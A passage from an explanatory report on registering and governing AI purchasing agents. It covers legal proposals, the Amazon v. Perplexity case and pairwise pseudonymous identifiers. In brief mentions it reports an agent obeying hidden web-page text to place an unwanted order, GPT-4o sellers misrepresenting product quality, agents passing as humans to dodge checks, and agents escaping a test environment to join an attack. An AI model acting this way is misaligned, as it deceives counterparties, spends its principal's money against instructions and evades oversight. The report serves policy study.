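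Experiments with language models give mixed results. Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers in a simulated market where only sellers knew a product's quality in advance. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only safeguard. They did so less when they could back their claims with a deposit, which they would lose if a buyer proved a claim false. This suggests that a model can respond to a financial penalty it has been told about, but the experiment tested only one model, which is now fairly old.

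*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such benefit when models could penalise each other. Players contributed to a shared fund and could then pay to punish other players. This option raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 units, but lowered language models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 units. The models often punished generous players, though, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to fair penalties.

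Models may also judge newcomers differently than people do. *CoopEval* (2026) found that giving models information about other players' reputations sustained cooperation less well than having them play repeatedly with the same partner. It also found that models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the last round than with players who had no history. If a supplier used such a model to decide whom to trust, an agent with a bad record might gain by taking a new name, even though the supplier meant to be cautious with newcomers.

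Until there is better evidence, the supplier should aim penalties at the person or company that controls the agent, because those penalties can work even if the agent knows nothing about them. If the purchasing agent misreads a web page and orders 400 cartridges by mistake, fear of losing a deposit would not have helped it read the page correctly, but the office could have tested it more carefully or given it less money to spend.

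## Registration in law and public policy

The ink supplier can refuse an unregistered agent, but only the law can decide who is liable for what the agent did or make other shops consult the same register. Legal scholars have proposed several registers for AI agents, and they disagree about who should have to register, who should have to check, and what an unregistered agent should be unable to do.

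### Werbach's three tiers

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes making registration voluntary and rewarding it. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration records defined attributes and creates what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object", much as filing papers with a state creates a company. As an incentive, it also brings legal protection modeled on limited liability in company law. Under limited liability, the people behind a company normally lose only what they put into it, but if they abuse that protection, a court can "pierce the veil" and make them pay from their own money.

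Full registration adds a surety bond and a Ricardian contract. The bond, which the owner posts through a smart contract, guarantees payment of claims up to a fixed amount. The Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and software can read, sets out how to resolve disputes.

The bond is probably the most useful part for the supplier. An agent with complete status can leave up to €60,000 of orders unpaid in 30 days. If the office had to deposit that sum and borrowed it at 8%, it would pay €4,800 a year in interest. An insurer that guaranteed the sum for a 2% premium would charge only €1,200, because it keeps its money until there is a claim. The saving disappears if the smart contract requires someone to lock up the full amount in advance. One bond may also have to cover many creditors. If the agent buys on the same terms from ten suppliers, it can owe them €600,000, and the bond would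 repay each supplier a tenth of its debt.

Limited liability could leave the supplier worse off. Without it, the supplier can claim an unpaid bill from everything the design office owns. If standard registration separated the agent's debts from the office's, the supplier might be able to claim only what the agent's own legal entity held, plus any bond. The supplier should check the size of the bond before raising an agent's ceiling because the agent has moved up a tier.

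Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need, so that registration and insurance reinforce each other without a government mandate. An insurer can set a sensible premium for the purchasing agent only if it knows what similar agents have cost in the past. But an owner who plans to cheat has little reason to register or buy insurance voluntarily.

### Hadfield's duty to check

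*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes compulsory registration for AI agents. Hadfield notes that anyone suing a company needs a name and address for the court papers, and that companies must file both with the state where they do business. An AI agent that works for days without its user has no such record, so Hadfield wants agents to have public, durable and traceable identification.

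The information the register needs depends on who is liable. If a legislature makes the user or the model's developer responsible for an agent's actions, the register must connect each agent to that party. If it lets agents own property and be sued in their own names, the register must record each agent's assets, and the agent will need enough money or insurance to pay claims. Hadfield doesn't choose between these rules but argues that both need a register.

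In Hadfield's view, private registries are not enough because they govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. Suppose the purchasing agent hires a van and the driver damages a neighbour's gate. The neighbour has never joined a registry or dealt with the agent, so needs a public record to find out whom to sue.

Hadfield would enforce registration by requiring anyone who deals with an agent to verify that its registration is valid. Employers already face a similar requirement. They can be penalized if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, so the government doesn't have to find every violation itself. Revocation then becomes an "off-switch", because nobody who obeys the law will trade with an agent that has lost its registration. As with the supplier's own revocations, this works only if businesses keep checking. For AI models, Hadfield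 suggests that buyers might verify registration at every call.

The off-switch is too severe for most problems a supplier has. If the office's agent orders 400 cartridges by mistake, that hardly justifies cutting it off from every shop, bank and courier in the country. A public register would be more useful if it could also record narrower limits.

### A-corps and permissions in a public register

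Arbel and colleagues propose a register of "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run and people would own. For each A-corp, the register would list the owners, the public keys that can act for it, and the permissions of each key. One key might allow purchases of office supplies up to €500, in one country, until the end of December. When an agent placed an order with that key, the supplier would check its signature and permissions against the register, so an order for €600 would fail.

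This would give the supplier an official figure for what the principal has delegated, which it otherwise has to take from the agent's token. Under company law, a supplier that deals with a human employee may have to guess whether the employee has authority to buy, and the answer may depend on a conversation the supplier was not part of. An A-corp, by contrast, could not argue that its agent had exceeded its powers, because the law would treat every action with a valid certificate as the company's own.

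The office might like that rule less, because the A-corp would have to pay for the €480 order for photo cartridges. Hidden text on a web page induced the agent to place that order, but it was within the agent's €500 limit. Publishing the limit also gives a seller less reason to offer a better price, since the seller would know that the agent can spend €500. The register could avoid this by returning only a yes or no when a supplier checks a particular order.

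Arbel and colleagues expect some owners to register voluntarily, because A-corps would have limited liability and customers would want someone they could sue. But they argue that the law will eventually have to require registration. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to choose whom to deal with. Some agents will present false credentials, some buyers and sellers will both prefer secrecy, and some businesses will prefer not to ask whether an agent is registered.

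The proposed mandate would require agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp, and would require businesses and platforms to check that they do. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate financial services, and presenting a false credential could be a crime. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

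*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes that an agent be kept out of a market of agents until someone has verified its owner. This rule would be easier to introduce than a national mandate because a market's operator can turn away unverified agents at once, but it would not cover agents that trade elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who must register | Who must check | What an unregistered agent may not do |
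|---|---|---|---|
| Werbach | Nobody, but registration brings legal protection | Nobody, though insurers would have a reason to | Claim that protection |
| Hadfield | Autonomous agents that do business | Those who deal with them | Trade with anyone who obeys the duty to check |
| Arbel and colleagues | Agents that take economically significant actions, through an A-corp | Businesses and platforms | Take those actions lawfully, or use legitimate financial services |
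| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Agents that want to enter the market, with a verified owner | Presumably the market's operator | Enter the market |

Werbach would build the register on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues think this would be a mistake, because blockchains are designed to work anonymously and without government, while the purpose of a register is to let the state find an agent's owner.

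### What governments have done

Existing laws mostly register products and companies, not individual agents.

| Measure | Status | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| China's registers of algorithms and chatbots | In force | Services that companies offer to the public |
| Wyoming's and Tennessee's laws on decentralised organisations | In force | Organisations that software helps to govern |
| The EU AI Act's database of high-risk systems | Adopted, but the duty to register does not apply yet | Providers and their high-risk systems |
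| The AI AGENT Act, a US federal bill | Proposed | Companies that provide agents to consumers |
| Delaware's company form for AI agents | Proposed | Companies in a supervised trial |

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to enter a high-risk system in the database before putting it on the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, but an agent that buys ink is unlikely to qualify. Each entry describes a product, so 10,000 offices using the same hiring agent would share one entry, and a website could not use it to tell a careful office from a fraudulent one. The Act does include a small version of Hadfield's duty to check, since a public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the database.

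Wyoming and Tennessee passed laws for organisations whose members make decisions through software, often on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues cite these laws as evidence that American states will recognise a legal entity without conventional human managers.

According to Fortune (2026), Delaware's proposal would shield companies from liability only inside a supervised trial and only while they followed the trial's rules. The capital a company needed would be tied to its liability, and the plan would include a way to shut a system down. Consumer protection and criminal law would still apply in full. The argument for the plan is that, without a legal way to operate, such businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

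Of these measures, the AI AGENT Act comes closest to making access depend on registration. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would let people authorise an agent to use large online platforms on their behalf, on the same terms as a user. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could later deregister it. NIST would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity, registration status and actions.

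The bill would require registered agents to follow their users' instructions, protect users' data and keep auditable records in real time. It doesn't settle who pays if an authenticated agent misunderstands an instruction or obeys hidden text on a web page, so a platform couldn't tell from an agent's registration who would cover the loss.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who is logged in. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that its agents were not welcome. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a User-Agent string that would have shown Amazon when an agent was active and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

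On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The judge relied on an earlier case in which a company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

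The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside on 4 August. The central question in Judge Milan Smith's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), is who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and the court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool. It was therefore probably the user, not Perplexity, who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

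Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed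 (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the software worked, so its reasoning would not protect Perplexity if the company's own computers contacted Amazon directly.

No court has yet decided in this case that a shopping agent must identify itself, and none has ordered Amazon to admit one. The August opinion concerned a preliminary injunction under two computer-access laws, and it didn't decide whether a shop may exclude agents through its terms of use or its software. Amazon has continued to exclude agents through its software, and blocked Meta's Muse from its store in September. The ink supplier is in much the same position. It can try to block undeclared agents or give them low limits, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning it will have difficulty using computer-access law against the company that makes them.

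### Registration as a way to exclude

Websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, which is a serious objection to compulsory identification. Amazon, for example, has a commercial reason to keep out other companies' agents because it has launched its own. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon says Perplexity's Comet is a security risk. Both explanations could be true, and a judge would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

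Two civil-liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the access laws. If a website's owner could make an agent's visit unlawful just by objecting to it, the owner would also decide which tools people may use to read the site.

The AI AGENT Act addresses the objection by combining a duty to register with a right of access to large platforms. The platforms would have to offer registered agents fair and non-discriminatory terms and access "functionally equivalent" to what their own agents get. They could still impose security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access, but would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. The bill has an important gap, because it is written for agents that use a separate entrance and, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, doesn't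 address agents that control a user's browser, as Comet does.

A right of entry also gives attackers more ways in, so the platform must be able to refuse some agents. One fair test of a refusal would be whether the platform applies the same conditions to its own agent. Limits based on registration status do better on this test than bans on particular brands. If a supplier publishes the facts it requires for a €2,000 ceiling, any agent's owner can try to meet them, and a rejected owner can point to the requirement that the supplier assessed wrongly.

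Governments can misuse a register too. Under Hadfield's scheme, an official who revoked a critic's registration could stop the critic's agent from trading with any law-abiding business. Under the scheme of Arbel and colleagues, the agent would also lose access to its bank. The more activities require registration, the more an owner needs notice, stated reasons and a quick appeal before a revocation takes effect, except in an emergency.

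### The cost for small firms

Large firms can spread the cost of registration over more customers. Suppose the records, audits and legal advice needed to comply with the AI AGENT Act cost every provider $200,000 a year. A company with 10 million users would pay two cents per user, while a start-up with 1,000 users would pay $200. The bill would also restrict the use of customers' data for advertising, which could push providers towards subscriptions. That may be good for users, but a large company can more easily offer its agent free and recover the money elsewhere.

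Warner's office hopes for the opposite effect. Its summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), argues that start-ups will be able to compete on equal terms with the biggest companies because those companies will have to let other firms' agents in. A start-up that Amazon would otherwise block may find $200,000 worth paying.

Registration could also be cheap. Biometric Update reports that under the draft bill the FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. But a platform would learn little about an agent from its provider's unchecked attestation. Certification by a recognised body would be stronger evidence, since it would create a presumption that the provider complied, but established firms can afford it more easily.

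A requirement that grows with the permission would be fairer than a single national standard for every agent, which would be either too expensive for small offices or too weak for large orders. At a 2% premium, a €1,500 bond for partial status costs €30 a year, while the bond for complete status costs €1,200 a year. A new office could start with the small bond and buy the larger one when its orders justified it.

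### Agents that never register

Registers work well for recording people who have nothing to hide. Hadfield, like Arbel and colleagues, tries to reach the rest through the businesses they deal with, since even fraudsters need suppliers. This should deter an owner who needs ordinary shops and banks. It won't help where the other party is also breaking the law, or where the agent works from abroad and deals only with businesses abroad. Arbel and colleagues accept that countries will eventually have to recognise one another's registers, as they now recognise one another's companies.

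Some agents break into systems instead of requesting access. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They exploited weaknesses in its systems, so a duty to check registrations before granting access would not have stopped them. Davis Wright Tremaine still sees the incident as support for auditable records and authentication standards, which could help investigators afterwards.

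A duty to check agents' registration applies only when a business knows it is dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues promise that people who shop for themselves would face no new checks, so an unregistered agent could avoid the check by passing as a person, as some agents already do when they browse. A strict mandate could make this more common, because only agents that identify themselves as agents would have to prove they are registered.

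The law could punish owners who disguise their agents, but someone would have to find them first. Checks seem more promising at the points where people also have to prove who they are, such as when opening a bank account or applying for credit. This favours the lighter version of the A-corp mandate, at least in finance. The supplier can already do something similar by shipping on credit only to buyers it has verified, whether people or agents, so that an agent gains nothing by disguising itself.

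### Hiding the owner's name

A public register could reveal a great deal about agents' owners. Suppose the office manager also has an agent that orders medicine and reads a support forum for her illness. If the agent shows the same registration number everywhere and the register lists its owner, the forum's operator can look up her name.

The usual reply is to have an intermediary hold the name, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a credit card, where the bank knows the customer and the shop sees only a valid card. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and record every change of owner publicly, so a shop that can look up an A-corp's number could also find out who owns it. The comparison works only if the shop can't see the register's ownership records.

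A closed register hides the manager's identity from shops and strangers, but not from whoever runs the register or a thief who copies it. Moltbook's exposed database shows how a single mistake can reveal every record at once. Even if her name stays secret, the pharmacy and the forum can compare records and see that agent 4471 visited both.

### A different identifier for each service

Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers prevent this simple comparison. The registrar gives each service a different number for the same agent or owner, so the ink supplier might see 7F3A while a paper merchant sees C91E. Each number stays the same over time, so the supplier can still recognise a returning customer, keep a record of its bills and suspend it. If the number identifies the owner, the supplier can also apply one shared limit to all that owner's agents. NIST's digital identity guidelines allow pairwise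 identifiers for people, and OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one site through another, also supports them.

The registrar doesn't have to invent and store every number separately. It can calculate them with a hash function:

identifier for a service = hash(service's name, owner's internal number, registrar's secret)

Each service's name produces an identifier unrelated to the others. The secret is necessary because internal numbers are easy to guess. Without it, the paper merchant could calculate the supplier's identifier for owner 1, owner 2 and so on until it found a match. If the secret leaks, all the identifiers can be linked in this way.

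The agent also needs a separate key for each service. If it signs requests to both shops with the same key, they can link the requests by matching the public key, even though the identifiers differ. A shared delivery address or card number can also let them link the requests. Pairwise identifiers therefore protect someone who reads forums better than someone who has parcels delivered.

Pairwise identifiers prevent services from tracing an agent from one to another without the registrar's help. Suppose a fraudster's agent has partial status at 20 shops, orders €50 a day from each and pays nobody for 30 days. Each shop loses €1,500, perhaps too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but the total is €30,000. If the agent had one common number, the shops could quickly discover that they had the same debtor, and the first to notice could warn the rest. But a shop that knows the agent as C91E can't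 recognize it from a warning about 7F3A. Shops can't match an agent's good record elsewhere either, so an honest office has to start with a newcomer's limits at every shop.

The registrar can reconnect the records when necessary. If a shop reports agent 7F3A with evidence, the registrar finds the owner and tells the other 19 shops to suspend the agent under the numbers they know it by. A court could order the registrar to release the owner's name. The registrar has to handle reports carefully, because one false accusation could get an agent suspended at all 20 shops. It also has to know which shops the agent uses. If every shop checks with the registrar on every order, the registrar can assemble the shopping history that the separate numbers were supposed to hide.

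The same problem affects a bond that many shops share. No shop can see what the agent owes the others, so each may think the full €60,000 is available to it. The registrar or the insurer would have to track the total the agent owes and tell each shop how much cover remained before the shop shipped goods on credit.

A compromise is to use a separate number with each group of related services, much as each of Friedman and Resnick's once-only names covers one community. If all office suppliers saw 7F3A, they could share warnings about unpaid bills, and a good record with one would count with the others. But they would also learn more about the office's buying than they need to, and an owner with a bad record with them could still start again without it in another trade.
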